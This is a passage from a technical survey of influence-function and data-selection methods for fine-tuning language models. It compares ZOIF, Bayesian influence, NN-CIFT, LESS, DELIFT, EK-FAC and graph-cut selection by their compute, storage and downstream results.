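Random directions make the gradient estimates noisy. He and colleagues used 30 directions per example, so for a model with 70 million parameters, the typical error in one example's estimated gradient is about 1,500 times the length of the gradient itself. The scores are less noisy because they depend only on the part of the error that lies along a training example's gradient. Before any curvature correction, that part is roughly equivalent to an error of 0.18 in cosine similarity. This is still much larger than a true cosine of, say, 0.05, so ZOIF depends on averaging over many target examples.

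He et al. prove bounds on the difference between ZOIF and the same calculation with exact gradients. The main bound assumes positive curvature in every direction, but language models have flat directions. A second bound needs positive curvature only within a small subspace, but it also requires the search to stay inside that subspace. They start from pretrained models without training them on the candidate data, so they describe the result as a local proxy for influence. On Qwen3-0.6B, a version without curvature selected data about as well as the full method, which gives little reason to think the second step recovers useful curvature.

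Two related methods, Z0-Inf and For-Value, use forward passes. According to He and colleagues, Z0-Inf compares how losses change across checkpoints saved during training, while For-Value combines the model's final-layer representations with its prediction errors.

### Bayesian influence functions

The methods so far move the model in a direction chosen for the query. *Bayesian influence functions* instead move it around at random near its trained parameters and record which losses rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues define a probability distribution over parameters w,

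$$p(w)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i;w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big).$$

Parameters are more probable if they fit the training data well and lie close to the trained parameters θˢ. The constant γ controls how close they must stay, much as damping does in the influence formula. The influence of z on q is the covariance of their losses under this distribution,

$$I_B(z,q)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z;w),\,L(q;w)\big),$$

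with the sign reversed from theirs so that a positive value means z helps.

A covariance measures influence because giving z slightly more weight makes parameters with a high loss on z less probable. If those parameters also have a high loss on q, the average loss on q falls. The derivative of that average with respect to z's weight is exactly minus the covariance.

In the one-parameter model, this comes close to the usual formula. With γ = 0, the distribution is normal with mean 3 and variance 1/3. The covariance between the losses on 6 and 7 is 12 × 1/3 + 1/18, or about 4.06, compared with the usual estimate of 4 for removing the 6. The extra 1/18 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the usual formula leaves out.

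The covariance can't be calculated exactly for a neural network, so Kreer and colleagues estimate it from samples. They sample parameters by taking gradient steps on small random batches, adding noise, and pulling the parameters back towards θˢ. At each sample, they run a forward pass on every training example and query and save the losses. The covariances of these losses give the whole influence matrix, and saving the loss of each token gives a matrix of token pairs from the same passes. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the most strongly linked token pairs included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three".

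The method needs no Hessian, so it avoids the error of approximating one, but it introduces sampling error. With 2,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.02. Among a million unrelated training examples, the highest correlation would reach about 0.11 by chance. The real error is larger because successive samples resemble one another.

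Kreer and colleagues compared their scores with the results of retraining an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10. The scores predicted those results about as well as EK-FAC, and slightly better when the set of training examples was small. On Pythia-14M, a very small language model, the scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. The links between tokens such as synonyms and translations in the larger model are suggestive, but an ordinary embedding model would also place such tokens close together.

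### NN-CIFT: learning to predict the scores

All the methods above still run the language model on every training example. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür's NN-CIFT runs it on only a small part of the data. It computes true scores for 5% of the training examples against 5% of the target examples. With 15,000 training examples and 5,000 targets, that is 750 × 250 = 187,500 pairs, or 0.25% of all pairs. A small network trained on these scores then predicts the other 99.75%.

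An embedding model first turns each text into 1,024 numbers. The network receives the 2,048 numbers for a pair of texts, passes them through a hidden layer of 100 units, and outputs one score between 0 and 1. It has 2,048 × 100 + 100 = 204,900 weights.

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür give inconsistent figures for the network's size relative to a language model, including 0.0007% and 0.0077%. Dividing the parameter counts gives 0.014% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.0026% for the 8-billion one and 0.0009% for the 22.2-billion one. These percentages leave out the embedding model, which Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür acknowledge is often larger than the network.

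The evaluation divides the matrix into four quadrants, according to whether the network saw the training example, the target, both or neither while it was learning. This tests whether the network can score new examples without further training. The errors are mean squared errors in predicting DELIFT's scores on MixInstruct, an instruction dataset.

| Quadrant | Training example | Target | Pairs | Error |
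|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Seen | Seen | 187,500 | 0.072 |
| Q2 | Seen | New | 3,562,500 | 0.072 |
| Q3 | New | Seen | 3,562,500 | 0.062 |
| Q4 | New | New | 67,687,500 | 0.063 |

Q4 matters most because it contains 90% of the pairs. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür conclude from the similar errors that the network works on new data without retraining. But all four quadrants come from the same dataset, so the result applies only to new data of the same kind. They leave different types of data to future work.

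Errors would also be similar across the quadrants if the network had learned very little, so the baselines are important. The two baselines are a random number between 0 and 1 and a constant prediction of 0. Both are weak, because a random guess has an expected squared error of at least 1/12 (0.083) whatever the true scores are, and predicting 0 is poor unless most scores are close to 0.

Predicting the average score for every pair would be a better baseline, with an error equal to the variance of the scores. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that error would be 0.083, and the network's average error of 0.067 would be about a fifth lower. But Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür attribute the network's success partly to most pairs having the same influence. This suggests that the variance is smaller, so predicting the average might do as well as the network or better.

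Their test of different embedding models gives more reason for doubt. With the same embedding model and again 5% of the data, the average error over five runs was 0.051 in Q1 and 0.084 in Q4. A larger embedding model reduced the error in Q1 to 0.026 but left it at 0.083 in Q4. The network fitted its training pairs more closely without getting better at predicting new ones. Always predicting 0.5 would also give an error of 0.083 if the scores were evenly spread.

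Squared error is a poor measure of how useful the predictions are. Someone choosing data needs the examples in the right order, especially near the top. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür found that unusually high or low scores were rare, so a network could miss all of them and still have a small average error. A rank correlation between the predicted and true scores would test the ordering directly.

The embeddings also limit what the network can learn. "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" probably have similar embeddings because their wording is nearly the same, so the network will tend to give them similar scores, even though only the first is correct. The network is also trained on scores from one particular language model. If that model changes, those scores may no longer apply, and the embeddings would not reflect the change.

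Even a perfect predictor would have the faults of the method it copies. A network trained on DELIFT's scores, for instance, predicts how much an example helps in a prompt, not in training. Fitting a smooth function may average out some random noise in those scores, but it can't correct a systematic difference between them and the effect of training. To predict that effect, the network would have to learn from the results of retraining.

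## Counting the cost in forward and backward passes

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür count model passes to support the claim that pointwise methods need less computation than pairwise ones. For M candidate training examples and N targets, they count MN forward passes for DELIFT, M + N backward passes for LESS and M forward passes for SelectIT. These counts show how each method's computation grows with the data, but they leave out constant factors, which can be large.

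*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) gives some of the constants. The paper's method, GRAPE, compares several answers to the same instruction and keeps the one the model finds most probable, so it needs one forward pass per candidate. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass and then a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, so the total is about 3F, where F is the computation for one forward pass. LESS needs a gradient for every example at each of its T checkpoints, or 3T(M + N)F in all. With four checkpoints, that is 12(M + N)F, six times the computation for M + N backward passes alone.

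### When a matrix needs a pass for every pair

Because DELIFT's prompts combine a training example with a target, 100 million pairs take 100 million predictions. Gradient scores have a simpler form,

$$s(z,q)=\varphi(z)^{\top}\psi(q),$$

where φ(z) depends only on the training example and ψ(q) only on the target. M + N gradient passes produce all the vectors, and MN dot products then fill the matrix. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür give this reason for listing LESS as linear even though it scores every pair.

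By the same reasoning, DELIFT (SE) needs one forward pass per text because it compares embeddings, but the paper's table lists it at MN passes. For the paper's matrix of 75 million entries, one pass per text comes to 20,000 passes through a model with 355 million parameters.

Dot products take little compute only if the vectors are short. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the dot product of two full gradients takes 14 billion operations, or 1/500 of a forward pass on a 500-token text. With 100,000 training examples and 1,000 targets, the 100 million dot products would take as much compute as 200,000 forward passes. If a projection shortens each gradient to 8,192 numbers, all the dot products at all four LESS checkpoints take about 6.6 × 10¹² operations, which is less than one forward pass.

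EK-FAC scores also split into two vectors, but EK-FAC usually recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. With b queries per batch, scoring takes about 3(MN/b + N)F of compute. Kreer and colleagues therefore list EK-FAC's scoring compute as growing with the product of the two dataset sizes, which they say assumes recomputed gradients. If all the queries fit in one batch, the compute drops to 3(M + N)F.

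Ko and colleagues' mirrored influence method replaces the training gradients with forward passes, but it needs an altered model for each query. It can reuse the original model's losses across queries but not the altered models' losses, so a full matrix takes M(N + 1) forward passes plus the updates. The method saves computation for a single query, or when only the average over a target set matters, because each case needs only one altered model.

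Bayesian influence functions also have the factored form. Each example's vector lists its losses, one for each sampled set of parameters. With D samples, this takes D(M + N) forward passes, which grows linearly with the size of the data, but D is large. With 2,000 samples and 100,000 training examples, this is more than DELIFT's MN passes unless there are over 2,040 targets.

### A worked example

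The table is based on M = 100,000 training examples, N = 1,000 targets, a model with 7 billion parameters and 500 tokens per example. A forward pass on one example takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 7 × 10¹² operations in total. Times are calculated from an assumed speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on one GPU. Choe and colleagues reached roughly this speed with LoGra on an A100, where they processed 4,696 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, at four operations per parameter per token. All the figures in the table are calculated, not measured.

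| Method | Cost in forward passes | In this example | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE, or SelectIT with one prompt and one model | M | 100,000 | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 |
| Mirrored influence, target set as a whole, 10 update steps | 2M + 30N | 230,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.0 |
| NN-CIFT trained on DELIFT scores | 0.0025MN | 250,000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 |
| *For comparison: training once on all M examples* | 3M | 300,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 |
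| LoGra, or EK-FAC with all targets in one batch | 3(M + N) | 303,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 |
| LESS, 4 checkpoints | 12(M + N) | 1,212,000 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| EK-FAC, 4 targets per batch | 3(MN/4 + N) | 75,003,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 970 |
| DELIFT | MN | 100,000,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 1,300 |
| Mirrored influence, each target separately, 10 update steps | M(N + 1) + 30N | 100,130,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁰ | 1,300 |
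| Bayesian influence functions, 2,000 samples | 2,000(M + N) | 202,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2,600 |

The table simplifies several methods, and the corrections don't all go the same way:

- DELIFT's prompts hold two examples, which doubles its cost to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Software can avoid most of the doubling by saving the model's intermediate results for the training example, which comes first in the prompt, and reusing them for every target.
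- Because LESS uses LoRA, the backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which cuts a gradient pass from about 3F to 2F and the total to about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.
- LESS also needs a warm-up run. Four passes over a 5% sample would add about 5% to its cost.
- EK-FAC has to fit its curvature matrices, and the Bayesian method takes a gradient step for every sample.

SelectIT's compute changes the most. It uses five rating prompts and three models, which have 90 billion parameters in total. If compute is proportional to model size, this multiplies the figure in the first row by 64, to 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations or 83 GPU-hours. That is about five times the compute LESS uses, so a pointwise method doesn't necessarily use less compute than a pairwise one.

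LESS with four checkpoints takes as much computation as four passes of ordinary training over all 100,000 examples. The ratio is the same if both use LoRA, which makes gradients take less computation. LESS therefore saves computation only if someone trains on the chosen subset many times or reuses the gradients for other targets. Otherwise, it is worth using only if it produces a better model.

Some of these methods need less compute if row averages are enough and the whole matrix isn't needed. Averaging the target gradients first leaves EK-FAC with a single query, so the batch limit no longer matters and the time falls from 970 hours to about 4. DELIFT still has to score every pair to compute the average.

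### Storing the gradients

At two bytes per number, one full gradient of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and 100,000 of them take 1.4 petabytes. After projection to 8,192 numbers each, the same gradients take 1.6 GB for one checkpoint or 6.6 GB for four.

There is also an exact way to save space. Since a layer's gradient comes from the inputs and output derivatives of each token, one can store those instead of their product. Liu and colleagues do this in dattri-LLM. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, a text of T tokens takes

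$$T(d_{\mathrm{in}}+d_{\mathrm{out}})\quad\text{numbers instead of}\quad d_{\mathrm{in}}d_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

In the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, storing the factors instead of the gradient saves space for texts of up to 614 tokens, but at 500 tokens the saving is only 19%. The saving is larger in wider layers. With 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, the factors for 500 tokens take less than a sixth of the space of the gradient, though still far more than a short projection.

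Even short vectors take up a lot of disk space when saved for a whole pretraining corpus. LoGra's saved gradients for a billion tokens of web text took 3.5 TB, while EK-FAC saved only its curvature factors, which took 89 GB. Choe and colleagues say that disk space, more than computation, limited the size of their dataset. TrackStar's index for C4 takes up to 87 TB, according to Kreer and colleagues.

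Whether to store gradients or recompute them depends on how often new queries arrive. Choe and colleagues put storage at about $0.03 per terabyte-hour and an A100 at about $4 per hour. At those 2024 prices, keeping 3.5 TB costs about $77 a month. Recomputing LoGra's gradients for the billion tokens would take 59 GPU-hours, or about $237. Storage is therefore cheaper if a second round of queries comes within about three months.

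### Fitting the curvature

Methods that use a curvature matrix have to estimate it before they can score anything. For EK-FAC, Kreer and colleagues give the cost of fitting as

$$O\Big(N_{\text{fit}}\,d_{\text{total}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(d_{\text{in},\ell}^{3}+d_{\text{out},\ell}^{3}\big)\Big).$$

The first term covers the passes over N_fit examples through a model with d_total parameters. The second covers finding the principal directions of two small matrices in each layer ℓ. Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the number of parameters by four but the second term by eight, so the matrix work takes a larger share of the compute in wider models.

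Choe and colleagues timed the two stages of an EK-FAC fit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first stage ran at 1,740 tokens per second. The second, the eigenvalue correction, remeasures the curvature along each direction and ran at 419. At those speeds, a fit on 10 million tokens would take about 1.6 hours for the first stage and 6.6 for the second. The correction takes up most of the fitting time, which makes it easier to understand why Sindlinger and colleagues left it out.

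The fit depends on the model and the training data but not on the queries, so it can be reused for every query. It takes too much compute to be worthwhile for a few scores, but that compute is negligible when spread over millions. LoGra's projected matrices are smaller, and LoGra collects them during the same pass that saves the gradients.

### New queries and new training data

Developers usually have to extend the matrix of scores as new training data arrives and people think of new behaviours to explain. The next table gives the compute, in forward passes, needed to add one row or one column to the worked example's matrix.

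| Method | One new target | One new training example |
|---|---|---|
| SelectIT with one prompt and one model | 0 | 1 |
| LoGra with saved gradients | 3 | 3 |
| LESS with saved gradients, 4 checkpoints | 12 | 12 |
| Bayesian influence functions with saved parameter samples | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| DELIFT | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Mirrored influence | 100,030 | 1,001 |
| EK-FAC without saved training gradients | 300,003 | 3 |

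Saved gradients make the biggest difference when a new query arrives. Without them, EK-FAC must go through the training data again, although one pass can serve the whole batch of queries. EK-FAC can score a new training example with little compute if the adjusted target gradients are still available, but 1,000 of those take 14 TB uncompressed.

To score a new training example, mirrored influence must either keep its 1,000 altered models, which take another 14 TB, or repeat the updates. The Bayesian method needs its 2,000 parameter samples, which take about 28 TB for the whole model. Restricting the updates or samples to a small part of the model would reduce the storage needed.

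Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür say an advantage of NN-CIFT is that it scores new data with little compute, whereas other methods must compute influence again for anything beyond the original data. The advantage is large over DELIFT, which needs 1,000 passes for each new example, but small over LESS, which needs only one gradient pass per checkpoint because the old gradients remain valid.

Saved gradients are valid only for the parameters at which they were computed, so after fine-tuning, a developer who wants influences on the new model has to compute them all again. The same is true of DELIFT's scores and SelectIT's ratings.

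### Scores computed during training

Training already computes gradients for every example. In-Run Data Shapley (Wang et al., 2025) calculates the scores during the training run, so it doesn't have to compute those gradients again.

The name comes from the Shapley value in cooperative game theory, which gives each player the average of what they add to all possible groups of the other players. For training data, the players are the examples and the payoff is the model's performance. Computed directly, this would require training on a huge number of subsets. A single training step is much simpler. As in the derivation of TracIn, a plain gradient step on a batch S lowers the loss on a target q by approximately

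$$\eta\sum_{z\in S} g_q^{\top}g_z.$$

Each example adds the same amount whichever other examples are in the batch, so its Shapley value for that step is η times the dot product of its gradient with the target gradient. Summing these values over the whole run gives a total like TracIn's, but it uses every step instead of a few checkpoints. Software can compute the dot products without forming a separate gradient for each example, as dattri-LLM does.

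In their compute table, Zhang and colleagues list such in-run methods as needing one full training run and no additional gradient passes for the training examples. This count leaves out the target set, whose gradient must be recomputed at every step because the parameters change. With batches of 256, one pass over the 100,000 training examples takes 391 steps. Including 16 targets in each step would add about 6% to the training compute, while including all 1,000 would make it almost five times as large.

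Zhang and colleagues raise two objections. Scoring the whole dataset requires training on all of it, which is inefficient for anyone trying to avoid that. The scores also reflect what the model needed at the step when it saw each example, which may not be what it needed from the start. Neither objection matters much to a developer who will train on all the data anyway and wants to know afterwards which examples contributed. For that developer, the main limitation is that the targets have to be chosen in advance. Explaining an unexpected output after the run would require another run or a method that works from saved checkpoints.

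One can also use the scores during the training step that produces them. dattri-LLM includes a tool that compares each example in the current batch with a target gradient and removes low-scoring examples from the parameter update. This saves no forward or backward passes, because the model has already processed the rejected examples.

### Measured times

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür timed the four methods on two A40 GPUs, with 15,000 training examples and 5,000 targets. The table shows the times in seconds for Llama-3.1-8B on MixInstruct. The last column is a recalculation.

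| Method | Original | With NN-CIFT, as reported | With NN-CIFT, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIFT (SE) | 218 | 48 | 58 |
| SelectIT | 6,671 | 64 | 381 |
| LESS | 10,843 | 74 | 589 |
| DELIFT | 68,076 | 217 | 217 |

In the original times, pairwise methods were not always slower than pointwise ones. DELIFT (SE) is pairwise, yet it took about a thirtieth of the time SelectIT did, because its scores factor and its model is small. SelectIT was faster than LESS, but only by a factor of 1.6 here and 2.3 on the Alpaca dataset. DELIFT was by far the slowest.

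DELIFT's running time is still too short for its pass count. Scoring 75 million pairs in 68,076 seconds means scoring about 1,100 pairs per second. Even if each of the two GPUs ran at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to an A40's theoretical maximum, an 8-billion-parameter model could process only 17 tokens per pair. A prompt with two instruction examples is usually much longer. The run may have covered fewer pairs than the full matrix or processed less text for each, so its time doesn't reliably show how long MN full passes take.

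Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür report that NN-CIFT cuts the time by 77–99%. Each of their 16 NN-CIFT times, across two models and two datasets, equals 47 seconds plus 0.25% of the original method's time, to within a second. This suggests that they calculated the time needed for the network's training scores as 0.25% of the original method's time instead of measuring it.

For DELIFT, 0.25% is the right share because the network trains on that share of pairs. But those pairs involve 5% of the examples, so LESS would still need gradients for 5%, and SelectIT would have to rate 5%. The last column of the table uses 5% for every method except DELIFT. Compute then falls by about 95% for LESS, 94% for SelectIT and 73% for DELIFT (SE). These are still large reductions, though SelectIT and LESS use at least five times the compute reported for them.

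The times also exclude running the embedding model that prepares the network's input. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür leave it out because NN-CIFT doesn't depend on a particular embedding model, and because people who work with text usually already have embeddings for search or clustering. The second reason is fair where suitable embeddings exist. Where they don't, computing them would add roughly the 218 seconds that DELIFT (SE) takes, which would double NN-CIFT's time for DELIFT. The network makes little sense for DELIFT (SE) itself, because once the embeddings are available, the true score takes a dot product of about a thousand multiplications, while the network needs about 205,000 to approximate it.

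Using a smaller language model also saves time. DistilGPT2 has about 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters, but DELIFT with DistilGPT2 took 8,058 seconds, 12% of the original time. Counting parameters and passes can therefore overstate the saving, probably because preparing prompts and moving data take time whatever the model's size.

LoGra's speed-up of nearly 6,500 times over EK-FAC comes partly from larger query batches. Choe and colleagues measured 12.2 pairs per second for EK-FAC and 79,004 for LoGra on one A100. EK-FAC had room for four queries at a time, while LoGra compared each batch of saved gradients with 256 queries. When LoGra also handled four at a time, it scored 1,600 pairs per second, 131 times EK-FAC's rate.

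These rates also leave out the time LoGra spends computing and saving the gradients. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries against a billion tokens. At its measured speeds, LoGra would need 59 GPU-hours for the gradients and less than 2 for the scores, making it about 185 times faster for the first 256 queries. If query compression allowed EK-FAC to handle all 256 in one pass, it might take around 180 GPU-hours, three times as long as LoGra. For each further set of 256 queries, LoGra would need only the scoring time of less than 2 GPU-hours.

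In Kreer and colleagues' timings, the faster method depends on the task. EK-FAC was around five times faster than the Bayesian method on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, but the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia language models. The Pythia test had only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, so EK-FAC's fitting time was spread over few scores. The test also measured the influence on each token of the queries, for which EK-FAC needs a separate scoring pass per token and the Bayesian method needs no extra passes. With 100,000 training examples and one score per target, the Bayesian method needs more than 600 times as many passes as EK-FAC if all the targets fit in one batch.

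Gradients can also take more than 3F to compute in practice. Ko and colleagues found that computing them on a vision transformer took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and used 5.36 times as much memory. One likely reason is that standard software sums gradients over a whole batch, and separating them by example is less efficient. At the 10.92 ratio, LESS in the worked example would take 57 GPU-hours instead of 16. Ko and colleagues' method was 30 times faster than influence functions and 40 times faster than TracIn at finding copies of CIFAR-10 images in the training data.

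## Choosing training data with pointwise and pairwise scores

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür claim that pointwise scores select worse data, based on a fine-tuning experiment. They used each method to select 30% of 15,000 training examples, fine-tuned a language model on the selection and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The MixInstruct figures measure how much the model's wording overlaps with the reference answers, and the last column repeats that test with 10% of the data.

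| Training data | Kind of score | MMLU, 30% | MixInstruct, 30% | MixInstruct, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 71.9 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| SelectIT | Pointwise | 73.0 | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| LESS | Pairwise | 76.7 | 51.2 | 37.5 |
| DELIFT (SE) | Pairwise | 79.8 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| DELIFT | Pairwise | 83.1 | 55.6 | 37.6 |
| All the data | None | 81.6 | 59.5 | 59.5 |

On MMLU, all three pairwise methods did better than SelectIT, and DELIFT also beat training on all the data. With 5,000 test questions, the choice of questions would rarely produce gaps of three points by chance. Random variation between training runs might produce gaps that large, but one run per method isn't enough to estimate it.

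The other results support the claim less. SelectIT came within a point of LESS on MixInstruct, and with 10% of the data every method scored within half a point of random selection. On another model, Phi-3, SelectIT beat LESS on both MixInstruct and Alpaca with 10% of the data.

Even a clear win for the pairwise methods wouldn't show that pairwise scoring was the reason. SelectIT is the only pointwise method and has no target set, and the methods also differ in their signals and selection rules. Only DELIFT and DELIFT (SE) share both a target set and a selection rule, and their MMLU scores differ by 3.3 points, almost as much as the 3.7 points between SelectIT and LESS. So changing the signal alone can produce a gap of the size that Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür attribute to pairwise scoring.

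### More pointwise methods and a larger pool

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more broadly in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. For each of seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to open-ended chat, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. They selected the examples from either a pool of 5.8 million or a random sample of 200,000 from that pool.

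One pointwise score was perplexity, used to select examples with either the highest values or values in the middle of the ranking. The other was IFD, which divides the model's loss on an answer given the question by its loss on the answer alone. Apart from LESS, the pairwise scores were cosine similarities of embeddings. RDS+ takes its embeddings from the hidden states of the model about to be trained, while NV-Embed and GTR are separate embedding models. The table gives averages over the seven tests.

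| Method | Kind of score | 200,000 candidates | 5.8 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | Pairwise | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | Pairwise | 44.2 | Not run |
| NV-Embed | Pairwise | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | Pairwise | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | None | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | None | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | Pointwise | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Pointwise | 38.7 | 35.8 |
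| Highest perplexity | Pointwise | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Every pointwise rule did worse than random choice. The rules did even worse when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million candidates, although the larger pool contained all the old ones. This is probably because the top 10,000 of 5.8 million have more extreme scores than the top 10,000 of 200,000. If the score is a flawed measure of quality, a larger pool contains more bad examples that score highly. For instance, the texts with the highest perplexity in a very large pool are probably mostly junk.

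IFD did much worse on some tests than on others. With 200,000 candidates, it scored 57.9 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test on which random selection scored 83.5. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat replies, it had the highest score of any method, 45.9 compared with 42.3 for RDS+. IFD has no target, so it selected the same examples for both tests.

These results are good evidence against ranking by perplexity or IFD when the goal is a specific skill. But they don't separate the effect of pairwise scoring from the effect of having target examples, because every pairwise method in the table had such examples and no pointwise method did.

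The method for selecting training data from the matrix also matters. In pilot experiments, Ivison and colleagues got the best results from a *round-robin* rule, which cycles through the target examples and selects the highest-scoring training example still available for each. When they selected one dataset for several tasks, alternating between tasks also worked better than averaging the tasks' scores.

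### Duplicates and submodular selection

A list of scores has another weakness, which remains even if the scores take the target into account. It contains no information about whether two examples teach the same thing. Suppose a developer can keep two of these three examples:

| Training example | Target 1 | Target 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Copy of A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
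| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Ranking by the mean selects A and its copy, which barely help target 2. DELIFT's facility location rule instead sums the best score for each target. The total is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 for A and its copy and 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 for A and B, so the rule selects A and B.

Facility location is an example of a *submodular* function, which means that an example adds less to a large selection than to a smaller one contained in it. If every member of S is also in T, and z is in neither, then

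$$F(S\cup\{z\})-F(S)\;\ge\;F(T\cup\{z\})-F(T).$$

In the example, B adds 1.0 to an empty selection but only 0.7 once A has been selected. The copy of A adds 1.2 to an empty selection but nothing once A has been selected.

Finding the best set of a given size would usually mean trying too many combinations to be practical. The greedy algorithm is a simple alternative that repeatedly adds whichever example raises F the most. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is submodular and never falls as the selection grows, the result reaches at least 63% of the highest possible F. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür credit such guarantees for DELIFT's lead over LESS. But the guarantee applies to F, which is useful only if it tracks how well the fine-tuned model will do.

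Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, found a case where facility location did worse than taking the top scores, using the same gradient features. They selected 0.5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, about 1,350, to fine-tune Llama-2-7B for MMLU. Their explanation is that about ten examples were enough to give every target a close match. After that, no candidate raised F noticeably, so the remaining choices were close to random. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür had 5,000 target examples, which may be why facility location worked better for them.

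Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a *graph cut*, which subtracts a penalty for similar training examples:

$$F(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\sum_q s(z,q)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{z,z'\in S\\ z\neq z'}}w(z,z').$$

Here s(z, q) is a LESS-style score, w(z, z′) measures how similar the gradients of two training examples are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose w is 1 for A and its copy and 0.2 for A and B. The sum counts each pair twice, so A and its copy score 2.4 − 2λ, while A and B score 2.2 − 0.4λ. A and B are the better choice when λ is above 0.125.

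Changing only the selection rule from top scores to the graph cut raised MMLU accuracy from 45.9 to 47.4. The scores of LESS and of the full method varied by about half a point between runs, so the gain is probably real. The first part of the formula needs only the row sums of the influence matrix, which give one number per training example. A developer can therefore avoid duplicates with a pointwise list and some way to compare training examples with one another.

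Duplicates do the most harm when the selection is small. LESS beat random choice on MMLU by 3.7 points when selecting 5% of the pool, but by only 0.2 when selecting 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues' full method beat LESS by 0.9 points at 5% and 2.7 at 0.5%. We can't attribute the whole gain to the graph cut, because the full method also adds as many as ten synthetic examples.

### When averaged influence does worse than chance

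Influence functions proper run into the same trouble if one averages over the target set and keeps the top scores. Heo and colleagues corrected for this with their second-order term for pairs of training examples. Let f be the average loss on the target set and H_f its Hessian. Let u_z = H⁻¹g_z be the direction in which z shifts the parameters, and u_S the sum of those shifts for the examples already selected. Adding z then lowers the target loss by approximately

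$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_z-\frac{1}{n^2}u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_z-\frac{1}{2n^2}u_z^{\top}H_f\,u_z .$$

The first term is the ordinary influence estimate. The middle term lowers the total when z shifts the parameters in the same way as examples already selected. The last term accounts for the size of z's own shift. At each step, the method adds the example with the highest total. It keeps only a running sum for the selected examples, so it never builds the full table of interactions.

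The one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2 and 6 shows what the correction does. Suppose the target is 4 and we can add more copies of the 6. The parameter is 3, so the target loss is 0.5.

| Fall in the loss on 4 | First extra 6 | Second extra 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the interaction terms | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Refitting the model | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Ordinary influence assigns the second 6 the same value as the first. The corrected estimate is nearly right for the first but too low for the second, because it still assumes that each 6 shifts the parameter by the same amount. Even so, it would correctly lead us to fill the second place with something other than a 6.

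To test the rule at scale, Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples separately for each of seven tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each selection and repeated this with five random seeds. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | SQuAD | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.8 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
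| Ordinary influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

Ordinary influence selected worse data than random selection did. Adding the interaction terms improved results by 9.5 points on average, and the method then beat random selection on every test. Because both versions use the same gradients, curvature and targets, this is strong evidence that the selection rule caused the poor results and that the gradients still contained useful information.

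AQuA questions have five answer choices, so guessing would score about 20%, and a score below 9% suggests that the model had trouble with the answer format. Without AQuA, LESS averages 69.9 and random choice 69.4, so LESS falls behind random choice in the overall average only because of that test. Ordinary influence still averages lower, at 63.4, mostly because of GSM8K.

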